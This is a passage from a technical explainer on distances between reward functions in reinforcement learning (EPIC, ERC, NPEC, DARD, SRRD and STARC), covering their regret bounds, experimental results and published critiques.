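Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of R_A over the coverage distribution. K must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability of either policy making a given transition is at most K times that transition's probability in the coverage distribution. If a transition has probability 1/1,000 in the coverage distribution and one of the policies is certain to make it at a particular time step, K is at least 1,000. If the transition has probability zero in the coverage distribution, no K is large enough and the theorem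 gives no guarantee.

The proof first bounds how much a single policy's return can change when one reward function replaces the other. The change is at most the discounted sum of the average gap between the two rewards on the policy's transitions. That average is at most K times the average gap over the coverage distribution, so the return changes by at most K/(1 − γ) times that second average. π_B does at least as well as π_A under R_B, so its shortfall under R_A is at most the sum of the changes in the two policies' returns, which is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times the average gap over the coverage distribution. For the standardised rewards, this gap is at most 2D, so the shortfall is at most 4KD/(1 − γ). Converting back to the original rewards multiplies this bound by at most 4‖R_A‖₂.

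The bound can be very loose. The two-state example has eight combinations of state, action and next state. A uniform coverage distribution gives each a probability of 1/8, while the best policy ends up staying in Y with certainty, so K is 8. The root mean square reward is 0.5 and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so the bound is 640 times D. For the version with the penalty, the bound is about 220, although the true regret is zero. No policy in this environment can lose more than 9.5, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.015.

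A tester can reduce K by leaving out transitions that never happen. Dropping the four impossible combinations in the two-state example would halve K to 4. But the tester would then compare rewards on a different distribution from the one used to compute the canonical forms, which Skalse and colleagues point out breaks some of EPIC's theorems. They also object that the bound covers only optimal policies and measures regret on the wrong scale.

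In continuous environments, a policy may visit only states along a thin line that random sampling never hits exactly, and then no finite K exists. For reward functions that change gradually, Gleave and colleagues prove a similar bound that replaces K with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability in one distribution has to move to match another.

The guarantee also holds in unseen environments, as long as the coverage distribution includes what the optimal policies do there. The rollout method tests only the training environment.

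The theorem gives no lower limit on regret, so a policy trained on a distant reward may still do well under the true one. No distance could give such a limit for every environment, because regret is always zero if rewards depend only on the states and the agent's actions don't affect which states it visits. In a 10-by-10 grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between their learned rewards and the true reward began to rise after about 400,000 steps of training, but new policies trained on the learned rewards did not get noticeably worse.

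### Two simpler alternatives

There were no established distances to test EPIC against, so Gleave and colleagues devised two.

Episode return correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns that two reward functions give to the same set of trajectories. It formalises a check that other researchers had made by eye, using scatter plots of one return against the other. In a long discounted episode, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential and s₀ is the starting state. If every episode starts in the same state, this change is constant and doesn't affect the correlation. If the starting state varies, shaping can give the distance almost any value between 0 and 1. Adding the same very large potential to two unrelated reward functions makes their returns vary almost entirely with the starting state, so the distance falls close to 0. Adding opposite potentials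 raises it close to 1.

Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) measures the L2 distance, or a similar one, from R_B to the closest function that shaping and positive scaling can produce from R_A. It holds R_B fixed because, if both functions could vary, both could be scaled towards zero until the distance between them vanished. NPEC then divides the result by the distance from R_B to the closest function that shaping can produce from a reward that is zero everywhere.

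The NPEC distance can depend on which reward function is held fixed. Suppose there are two states that the agent never leaves. R_A gives them rewards of 0 and 2, R_B gives both a reward of 1, and we measure the average absolute difference. Halving R_A gives 0 and 1, which differs from R_B by ½ on average. Every multiple of R_B differs from R_A by at least 1 on average. The distance is ½ in one direction and 1 in the other, so NPEC is not symmetric and therefore not a pseudometric.

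NPEC is also hard to compute. Outside small tabular environments, finding the closest function requires training a neural network to represent the potential, and the search may stop too early. NPEC divides one imperfect result by another, so the estimate can be too high or too low. In two simulated robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the estimates often exceeded 1, which should be the maximum.

### Tests on rewards written by hand

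The simplest test used a 3-by-3 grid in which the agent moves between neighbouring cells. The reward functions Sparse and Dense differ only by shaping and scaling, so their EPIC distance is 0, even though they look unrelated. Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy as long as the agent always goes where it intends to, but the distance between them is 0.27.

The reward functions Path and Cliff differ in the penalty the agent can receive if it slips. The direct route runs along the middle row, and under Cliff a wrong step off it can bring a penalty of 4. When slipping is likely enough, the best policy for Cliff follows the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but keeps the agent away from the edge. A rollout test in which the agent never slips would show no difference between Path and Cliff.

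In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. The comparison used five reward functions. The sparse reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the origin, and the dense reward is a shaped version of the sparse one. Each has a version with and without a penalty for hard acceleration. The fifth reward is the negative of the distance to the origin. The sparse and dense rewards are equivalent when both include the penalty or both omit it, and the estimated EPIC distance for these pairs was below 0.001. For one of the pairs, ERC gave 0.56 because the starting position varies, and NPEC gave 0.58 because its search had not found the best match.

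The team timed all 25 comparisons among the five functions and estimated how long it would take to train policies on them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 8,192 samples | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 65,536 samples | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
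| Training policies | 4 hours 6 minutes | – |

The paper's main text gives 31 hours for NPEC and its appendix gives 8 hours, but NPEC is the slowest by either figure.

EPIC is fast only when the reward functions are quick to evaluate. It computes separate averages for each sampled transition, so the number of evaluations is the product of two sample sizes. The 17-second version makes about 17 million evaluations, and the slower one makes more than a billion. A formula or a small neural network can handle this easily, but a large model that takes a second to score one transition would need a lot of computing time.

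ERC did better than EPIC at detecting similarities between running and backflipping rewards in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71, the value for unrelated functions, between every running reward and every backflipping reward. ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured moving in the same direction. Gleave and colleagues still advise against relying on ERC alone, because shaping can make its results misleading.

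### Predicting how trained policies will do

To test whether a small distance predicts good policies, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions from synthetic data generated with the true reward. One came from regression on the true reward values and one from preferences between short trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function and a policy together to imitate an expert. One of these depended only on states, and the other on states and actions.

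The team trained new policies on each reward function in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy from the original would run into it. They measured EPIC distances only in the original maze, with three coverage distributions: transitions from random actions, transitions from an expert, and a mixture in which control switched between the two. The table also includes Mirage, a reward function they wrote to fool the test. Returns closer to zero are better.

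| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
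| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned reward functions, those with a small distance also had a good return in both mazes. The AIRL rewards had large distances even though the policies trained alongside them did well. Distance and regret also tracked each other closely at checkpoints taken while the reward functions were still being trained.

The test is small, though, and almost any sensible measure would separate these functions, since two are very good and the other two are very bad. Within each pair, the distance is less informative. Measured on the mixture, one AIRL reward is more than twice as far from the true reward as the other, but their returns in the original maze differ by only about 12%. The policy trained on the preference reward did better in the altered maze than the one trained on the true reward, so a perfect reward function can evidently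 be harder to learn from than a slightly wrong one. EPIC can't detect this when the difference lies in shaping, because it removes shaping before comparing rewards.

The four learned functions also had the same order under all three coverage distributions, and each function's distance varied by less than a factor of two. The other measures were less stable. Under NPEC, the states-only AIRL reward was 96 times as distant as the preference reward with random coverage, but only twice as distant with expert coverage. Under ERC, the same ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

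### Mirage and the choice of coverage

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent trained on Mirage therefore has an incentive to go there, and its return is about as bad as that of an agent trained on the worst learned reward. But an agent acting at random seldom gets that far, and an expert heading for the goal has no reason to go near the spot. The estimated distance is 0.017 with random coverage, which makes Mirage look closer to the true reward than any of the learned functions. The estimate falls to 0.00005 with expert coverage, the same as when Gleave and colleagues compared the true reward with itself.

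The mixture reveals the problem because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then lead it away from the goal. The agent therefore reaches the mirage often enough to raise the distance to 0.397. NPEC and ERC show the same failure, and the mixture corrects it for them too.

The regret bound still holds for Mirage, but a policy that is optimal for Mirage spends its time at a spot that hardly appears in the coverage distribution, so K is enormous and a small D guarantees very little. A tester who measures a distance of 0.017 doesn't know K. Calculating K exactly requires knowing what the optimal policy for the learned reward does, and EPIC's main attraction is that nobody has to train that policy. In a finite environment, uniform coverage at least limits K to the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for an environment with 100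 states and four actions.

Spreading the samples more widely isn't enough if most of them land on transitions that never occur. One of the team's extreme distributions drew states and next states independently, so most of its transitions were impossible. With that distribution, the distance for Mirage was 0.00006.

At the other extreme, they confined a random agent to a tiny square away from the goal. Mirage again looked perfect, but the regression reward, which trains policies almost as good as an expert, now had a distance of 0.705, while the AIRL reward with the worst returns had a distance of 0.558. This is probably because the true reward hardly varies within so small an area, and correlation magnifies small errors when there is little real variation. The result is an exception to the rule of thumb, in the slides by Gleave and colleagues, that narrow coverage makes reward functions look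 more alike than they are.

They advise covering as many plausible transitions as possible and few impossible ones. The mixture worked for Mirage partly because Mirage's designers knew where the trap was. With a real learned reward, a similar trap could be anywhere that neither the expert nor the random agent goes.

### Later results

Yu and colleagues consider distances of this kind especially suitable for offline evaluation when a dataset includes the true rewards, and researchers still use EPIC that way. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a reward model that processes both images and text. Fine-tuning the model reduced the EPIC distance between its reward and the true reward in every environment tested. The paper treats this as a sign that the reward model itself improved, since a change in shaping alone would not have changed the distance.

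*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It covers methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code, an agent trains on it, and the language model revises the code based on what the agent did. For four such methods on 14 simulated robot tasks, the researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward function and the one supplied with the benchmark.

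All four methods produced rewards much closer to the benchmark's than random reward functions were. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random functions. Revising the code rarely brought the rewards closer. Between the first and last rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. Smaller distances did not generally go with better scores either. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the four others, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

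This is consistent with the regret bound, which concerns optimal policies and is far too loose to separate distances of 0.2 and 0.3. The agents also trained for a limited number of steps, so their scores depended partly on how easy each reward was to learn from. Coverage may also have mattered, because the researchers took their transitions from a policy that was already good at the task, much like the expert coverage under which Mirage looked perfect. Faults in the rewards for behaviour that a competent policy avoids would therefore have had little effect on the distances.

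## What if some transitions are impossible or were never sampled?

The impossible transitions in EPIC's canonical form can greatly outnumber the possible ones. In a corridor of 100 cells where a robot moves one cell left or right, there are 10,000 pairs of cells but only about 200 possible moves. A learned reward function may give meaningless values for the rest. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* uses the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. If the tester has only a log of past rewards, the log contains no value for such a jump. The DARD distance is designed to avoid the unreliable values, and the SRRD distance is designed to cope with the missing ones.

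### DARD

DARD, short for Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, needs a transition model, which is a simulator or trained network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It transforms each reward function into

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

and then takes the Pearson distance between the transformed rewards, as EPIC does. A is a random action, S′ is a state that the model predicts after s, and S″ is a state that it predicts after s′. EPIC would draw these next states from the whole environment.

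The first two averages use only moves that are possible under the model, but the last one can include impossible moves. Suppose the robot goes from cell 5 to cell 6. S′ is then 4 or 6, and S″ is 5 or 7. Three of the four combinations are ordinary moves, but the fourth is a jump from 4 to 7. The formula needs the last average to remove shaping. If R contains a potential Φ, the first two averages cancel Φ(s) and Φ(s′) but leave γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(S′). The last average cancels these remaining terms because it covers moves from S′ to S″. The jump in this example spans only three cells, while EPIC's can span up to 99.

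This cancellation works whatever the transition model predicts, so two reward functions that differ only by shaping and scaling have distance 0 even under a bad model. But a bad model can hide real differences. Collisions are rare in driving data, so a learned model of traffic might never predict one. Two reward functions that differ only in how they score collisions could then look equivalent, unless the transitions used for the comparison include some collisions.

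### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

The DARD team tested the distance in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding balls that move around at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They compared the true reward with five others:

- Shaped: the true reward plus potential shaping based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasibility: the shaped reward for possible transitions and random noise for impossible ones.
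- Regression: a neural network fitted to the shaped reward on real transitions.
- Shuffled regression: the same, but with next states shuffled during training, so that the network learned from the kinds of jumps that EPIC asks about.
- Preferences: a network trained on artificial preferences between short trajectories.

They also trained policies on each reward function and measured the policies' returns under the true reward function. The table gives averages over five runs, with distances measured on transitions from random actions.

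| Reward function | Bouncing Balls: DARD | EPIC | Return | Reacher: DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

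The regression reward trains good policies in both environments, but in Bouncing Balls its EPIC distance from the true reward is about as large as an unrelated function's would be. Shuffling the next states during training lowers this distance to 0.014, which is good evidence that the impossible transitions caused the problem. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward is, although policies trained on the preference reward earn less than half as much. DARD ranks these two rewards correctly, including with expert coverage.

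These results are a limited test of DARD's accuracy. Only the regression and preference rewards are of a kind that someone could learn in practice, so DARD had just one such pair to rank in each environment. The size of the distance is also hard to interpret, since a distance of 0.110 goes with a slightly lower return in Bouncing Balls, while a smaller distance of 0.064 goes with a very poor return in Reacher. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers also chose inputs that would make the network prone to errors on impossible transitions.

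Another experiment in Reacher used 128 reward functions with random weights on the distance to the target, the size of the action and reaching the target. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns, but much of this correlation came from whether the reward function rewarded or punished reaching the target. Some reward functions with small distances still produced poor policies, apparently because they gave so little reward along the way that the agent needed longer to learn.

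*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* repeated its main tests with learned transition models. A video on its project page shows the predicted and actual positions of the arm almost overlapping, except in some fast movements. Most DARD distances hardly changed. The main exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the distance for the regression reward fell from 0.184 to 0.143. Near the target, the learned model tended to predict movements that were too large, so it placed the arm clearly outside the target zone when the arm was actually near the zone's edge, where the reward functions disagreed most.

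DARD does badly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. It compares each reward with those of nearby moves, so if the real differences are tiny, it mostly measures the network's noise. In PointMaze, the maze task from the EPIC experiments, a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 with random coverage, but an EPIC distance of 0.015. When the researchers made each time step five times longer, so that a single move changed the reward more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. For the same reason, they had already lengthened the time step in Reacher and added a bonus for reaching the target.

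### Objections to DARD

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's transformation is not potential shaping, because its last term depends on s and s′ jointly, whereas shaping can only add one term that depends on s and another that depends on s′. They therefore question whether the transformed reward always ranks policies as the original does.

The corridor is an example where it does not. Suppose a reward function gives 0 for every possible move and 100 for the impossible jump from cell 4 to cell 7. Every policy then has an expected return of 0. With γ at 0.9, the last term lowers the transformed reward for going from 5 to 6 by 0.9 × ¼ × 100 = 22.5, and every other possible move stays at 0. Policies that often make this move now rank below policies that avoid it.

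The proof of EPIC's regret bound requires the canonical form to rank policies the same way the original reward does, so it does not carry over to DARD. The DARD paper does not prove a regret bound of its own. Skalse and colleagues worry that two reward functions could be close under DARD and still lead to large regret.

They also prove that DARD can give a nonzero distance to two reward functions that rank all policies alike. Their environment has three states in a cycle, and both of the agent's two actions move it to the next state in the cycle. Both reward functions give 0 for every possible transition, so all policies tie. For impossible transitions, one function gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. If the tester gives equal weight to all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, the DARD distance is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

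Comparing the functions only on possible transitions could avoid this result, but not in the corridor, where the impossible jump changes the transformed reward of a real move.

Skalse and colleagues also measured how well each distance correlates with regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments. The correlation was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. They generated these reward functions at random instead of learning them from data, so DARD had no unreliable values to avoid. Using the dynamics gave DARD almost no other advantage.

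### SRRD

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) is meant for people who know the rewards only for the transitions in a dataset. EPIC's usual estimate adds up the available rewards but divides by the number there would be if none were missing, so every missing reward counts as 0 and the shaping terms no longer cancel.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* demonstrates this with eight states and one action. The reward is 1 everywhere, plus shaping from random potentials with magnitudes up to 20. The canonical reward for any transition should be 0 whatever the potentials are. Over 1,000 random draws, the standard deviation of EPIC's estimate for one transition was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

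Some shaping can remain even when no transitions are missing, because EPIC's formula assumes that start states and next states have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the formula leaves a residual of γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)]. This residual is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the correlation. Missing transitions are a bigger problem because they leave behind part of Φ(s) and Φ(s′), which vary from one transition to the next.

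SRRD bases its averages on the states that actually follow one another in the data. S₁ stands for the states that follow s′, and S₂ for those that follow s, leaving out terminal states. S₃ stands for all the start states in the dataset, and S₄ for the states that follow them. A first attempt at a canonical form would be

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

This cancels Φ(s) and Φ(s′) but leaves the potentials of the four groups of states: γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄), on average. SRRD removes them by adding four more terms inside the average, one starting from each group:

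γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅).

S₅ stands for the states that follow S₁, and S₆ for those that follow S₂. Each new term cancels the potential of the group it starts from. The potentials of S₅ and S₆ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel as well.

The last two terms pair states that may be far apart, so their rewards will often be missing. Some should be available, because S₃ includes all of S₂ and S₄ includes all of S₁. If the tester filled the gaps with a learned network, these terms would again depend on rewards for impossible transitions, like the teleporting robot's. In the researchers' tests, estimating missing rewards by regression helped when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but generally made the distances worse when the reward was irregular.

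The extra terms also take more computation. With 100 transitions to compare and 100 state–action pairs for the averages, EPIC needs on the order of 10,000 reward lookups, and DARD and SRRD need on the order of a million.

### What the SRRD paper proves

If every reward in the formula is available, shaping has no effect on SRRD. When some are missing, the paper proves upper limits on the relative shaping error, the leftover shaping divided by the largest possible value of the canonical reward. If M is the size of the largest potential and Z the size of the largest unshaped reward, the limits are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The theorem assumes that the data include nearly all the transitions in which the second state actually follows the first.

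This is weak evidence that SRRD is more accurate. The proof allows up to 2M of leftover shaping for all three distances. The limits differ only because the proof divides this amount by 2Z for EPIC, 3Z for DARD and 6Z for SRRD, according to how many terms each formula has left. A longer formula therefore gets a lower limit even if it removes no more shaping. The paper acknowledges that the distances may not perform in this order in practice.

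SRRD has a regret bound, which DARD lacks. The bound, 32K‖R_A‖₂D/(1 − γ), has the same form as EPIC's but is twice as large for the same distance. The proof assumes that start states and next states have the same distribution and that every reward in the formula is available, so it does not cover the sparse datasets SRRD is designed for.

### Tests with sparse data

The main test used a 20-by-20 grid world and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls. The researchers sampled rewards from a reward function and a shaped version of it by letting an agent act at random, then measured the distance between the samples, which should always have been 0. As they added data, SRRD approached 0 sooner than DARD, and DARD generally sooner than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples never covered more than 10% of all conceivable transitions. SRRD still did best, and EPIC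 did hardly better than comparing the rewards directly, without trying to remove shaping.

EPIC does poorly here partly because it counts missing rewards as 0. Averaging only over the rewards that are present generally made the distances more accurate when data were sparse, although SRRD still performed best.

SRRD was sometimes far from the correct distance even when it did better than EPIC and DARD. In a 15-by-15 grid world, the researchers compared two shaped versions of one learned reward function, so the correct distance was again 0. Unrelated functions score about 0.71. SRRD gave about 0.58 using every possible transition. With samples from several different policies, it gave 0.56 to 0.64, while EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. SRRD's advantage disappeared when the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, because this noise is not potential shaping and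 none of the formulas can remove it.

### Identifying agents by their rewards

The second SRRD experiment tested whether a distance can be used to identify the agent a reward function came from. The researchers collected behaviour from different agents and produced many reward functions for each, writing some by hand and inferring the others with three inverse reinforcement learning methods: maximum entropy, AIRL and PTIRL. They then labelled 70% of the functions with their agent, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gave each remaining function the most common label among the labelled functions closest to it. The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy, averaged over the four kinds of reward. "Direct" means the Pearson distance between the original rewards.

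| Domain | Groups to tell apart | Direct | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Ten ways of moving | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | Ten ways of moving | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone Combat | Ten kinds of drone team | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
| StarCraft II, a strategy game | Ten kinds of army | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game | Three levels of human player | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
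| Robomimic, robot-arm tasks | One expert, a mix of people, or a machine | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| MIMIC-IV, hospital records | Patients with five types of illness | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

SRRD had the highest average in every domain, but DARD beat it on maximum entropy rewards in Bouncing Balls, AIRL rewards in StarCraft II and PTIRL rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. EPIC beat it on maximum entropy rewards in Drone Combat and PTIRL rewards in MIMIC-IV. None of these five gaps was larger than 1.1 percentage points. SRRD's lead over EPIC was statistically significant in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward, and its lead over DARD was significant in 24.

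Many of SRRD's largest leads came on the handwritten rewards, and the researchers had deliberately added shaping to some of these. The direct comparison is never far behind on average, so most of the information that identifies an agent is available without putting the rewards into a canonical form. The experiment also provides no evidence about regret, because a distance can work well for identifying which agent a reward function belongs to without predicting what a new policy trained on that function would do.

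### If the dynamics change

DARD assumes that the environment will work much the same at deployment as during the comparison. Suppose a house has a locked door between two rooms, and two reward functions disagree only about going through it. Neither the transitions in the data nor the nearby moves that DARD considers pass through the door, so the distance is 0. If someone later unlocks the door, the two functions could lead to very different behaviour. SRRD also fails to detect this disagreement if nobody has recorded a reward for going through the door.

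A tester who expects the door to open can add that move to the comparison, but a learned reward function may give it an arbitrary value. That value only adds noise to a comparison in the house as it is now, but the agent will act on it once the door is open. In Bouncing Balls, EPIC's large distances for the regression rewards were misleading because the agent could never make the jumps that the network had misjudged. In an environment where the agent could make those jumps, the distances would have reflected errors that could affect its behavior.

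## Can a distance track the worst possible loss exactly?

In a single known environment with finitely many states and actions, a distance can track the worst possible loss to within constant factors. The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances do this. Skalse and colleagues prove that each one gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret, and that any other distance with both bounds differs from them by at most constant factors. EPIC gives neither bound when regret is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

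Three of the researchers who developed STARC had argued for a more systematic approach a year earlier. In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) defined a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. They called the design of EPIC and DARD ad hoc, objected that both ignore only some of the harmless changes to a reward function, and warned of "serious pathologies" in some settings. Gleave had himself led the work on EPIC.

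### How STARC standardises a reward function

A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward function R with a canonical form c(R).
2. Divide c(R) by its size, using any norm (a measure of length such as L2). If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, using a norm or anything that always stays between two fixed multiples of a norm. The angle between the two results qualifies.

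The canonicalization function c must be linear, and it may change R only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. It must also give two reward functions the same canonical form exactly when those two changes can turn one into the other. EPIC's formula fails this last condition because it removes shaping but not redistribution.

The easiest choice to compute is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

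C(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

S′ is a random next state drawn from the environment's real transition dynamics. V(s) is the expected return of some fixed policy from state s under the reward function R. The policy can be any policy, as long as the tester uses the same one for both reward functions.

Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, since redistribution doesn't change the average reward of an action. The V terms remove shaping, because a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s) and V(S′) by Φ(S′), which cancels the terms that shaping added. The result is the action's advantage under the fixed policy.

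The other main choice is the minimal form, the reward function with the smallest norm that shaping and redistribution can produce from R, for some chosen norm. For the L2 norm there is always exactly one, the orthogonal projection of R that removes every component in the directions of shaping and redistribution. The table shows both forms for the two-state example, with V computed for the random policy, so V(X) = 2.25 and V(Y) = 2.75.

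| Move | Original reward | Value-adjusted form | Minimal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | −0.225 | −0.249 |
| Go from X to Y | 0 | 0.225 | −0.224 |
| Stay in Y | 1 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| Go from Y to X | 0 | −0.725 | −0.276 |

If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, both forms lower every policy's expected return by 2.5, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Over these four moves, the L2 length is 1 for the original, 1.07 for the value-adjusted form and 0.87 for the minimal form. Minimal forms give tighter regret bounds, but Skalse and colleagues found that they required too much computation for their experiments.

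The value-adjusted column matches the canonical form that EPIC gave for this reward. Up to a constant, EPIC's potential is the value function of a random policy in an imaginary environment where every action leads to a state drawn from the tester's distribution. In the two-state example, a random action also leads to a random state, so the two formulas agree. They give different results when the real dynamics differ from the imaginary ones.

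### Soundness and completeness

Skalse's two requirements can be written exactly, with range(J₁) standing for the gap in J₁ between R₁'s best and worst policies. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range(J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

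J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range(J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires d to be zero when each function, taken alone, gives all policies the same return. U and L may depend on the environment but not on the reward functions.

If a distance is sound, a small value guarantees that optimising R₂ cannot cause a large loss under R₁, however far the optimisation goes and wherever it starts. The distance is also complete if a large value guarantees that some policy change that counts as an improvement under R₂ causes a large loss under R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are sound and complete, and that they are zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

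The standard is stricter than it may look. The two-state reward and the version that adds a penalty of 5 for leaving Y have the same best policy, so optimising either one perfectly causes no loss under the other. But a policy that always goes from X to Y and leaves Y about 22% of the time has a return of −2.5 under the penalised reward, the same as going to X and staying there. Under the original reward, the first policy earns 6.2 and the second earns 0. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore leaves the penalised return unchanged but loses 65% of the available range under the original reward.

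### Why the angle determines the loss

A policy's occupancy measure is its list of discounted visit counts. The occupancy measures of all policies form a flat shape, and only the component of a reward vector parallel to this shape can affect how the reward function ranks policies. The angle between two reward functions' parallel components therefore determines how badly the functions can disagree.

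If the shape were a disc, the angle θ between the arrows would determine the worst possible loss exactly. J₂ is constant along one diameter, so an agent optimising R₂ may move from the policy at either end to the policy at the other. The difference in J₁ between those two policies is sin θ times the full range of J₁. The worst loss is therefore sin θ times that range for angles up to 90°, and the whole range for larger angles.

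In the penalty example the angle is about 38°, so a disc would give a worst loss of 62%. The actual worst loss is 65%, because the shape has four sides. A long, thin shape could give a worst loss much further from the disc's.

The proof of completeness places a small sphere inside the shape and applies the same argument there. Skalse and colleagues first show that the angle between two standardised rewards at distance d is at least a constant times d, and that projecting the rewards onto the shape can shrink this angle only by a limited factor. The loss then comes from two policies on opposite sides of the sphere that score equally under R₂.

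The proof of soundness starts like the proof of EPIC's bound, by limiting the loss on the scale of the standardised rewards. Multiplying by the norm of c(R₁) converts this to a bound on R₁'s scale. The last step replaces that norm with range(J₁). This works because a canonical form with zero range must be zero everywhere, so the range is also a norm on canonical forms. On a finite-dimensional space, any norm is at most a constant times any other.

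A sound and complete distance is unique in the sense that any two, d₁ and d₂, are each at most a constant times the other. The worst loss, as a share of the range, is at least L₁d₁ and at most U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two gives a limit in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

### What constant factors can hide

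The theorem does not justify that conclusion, because its constants can be very large. Suppose an agent starts in room A 99.9% of the time and in room B 0.1% of the time. In either room it presses a red or a blue button, and then the episode ends. The true reward is 1 for red and 0 for blue. One learned reward function swaps these rewards in room B only, and another swaps them in room A only.

With the value-adjusted form and the ordinary L2 norm, both learned reward functions are as far from the true one as an unrelated function would be. But the error in room B can cause a loss of at most 0.2% of the range, while the error in room A can cause a loss of the full range. The theorem still holds, but U and L differ by a factor of at least 500.

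A different member of the family does much better here. If the tester weights each room by how often the agent starts there and adds up absolute differences instead of squares, the distances are 0.002 and 1.998. Both versions satisfy the uniqueness theorem, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them. A distance such as 0.1 also can't be interpreted in terms of regret until someone works out the constants for that environment and choice of norms.

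### The case against EPIC

EPIC's regret bound is proportional to the size of the reward function, so it can be very large even when the choice of policy makes little difference to the total reward. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be judged against what the agent could have gained. If a policy loses 1 point and the best and worst policies are barely more than 1 point apart, the agent has done about as badly as possible, whatever the rewards are elsewhere.

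EPIC's original bound covered only optimal policies. A later extension holds in every environment for any two policies where R₂ ranks the second at least as high as the first. The bound still depends on the size of the reward, though, and rewards for impossible transitions count towards that size.

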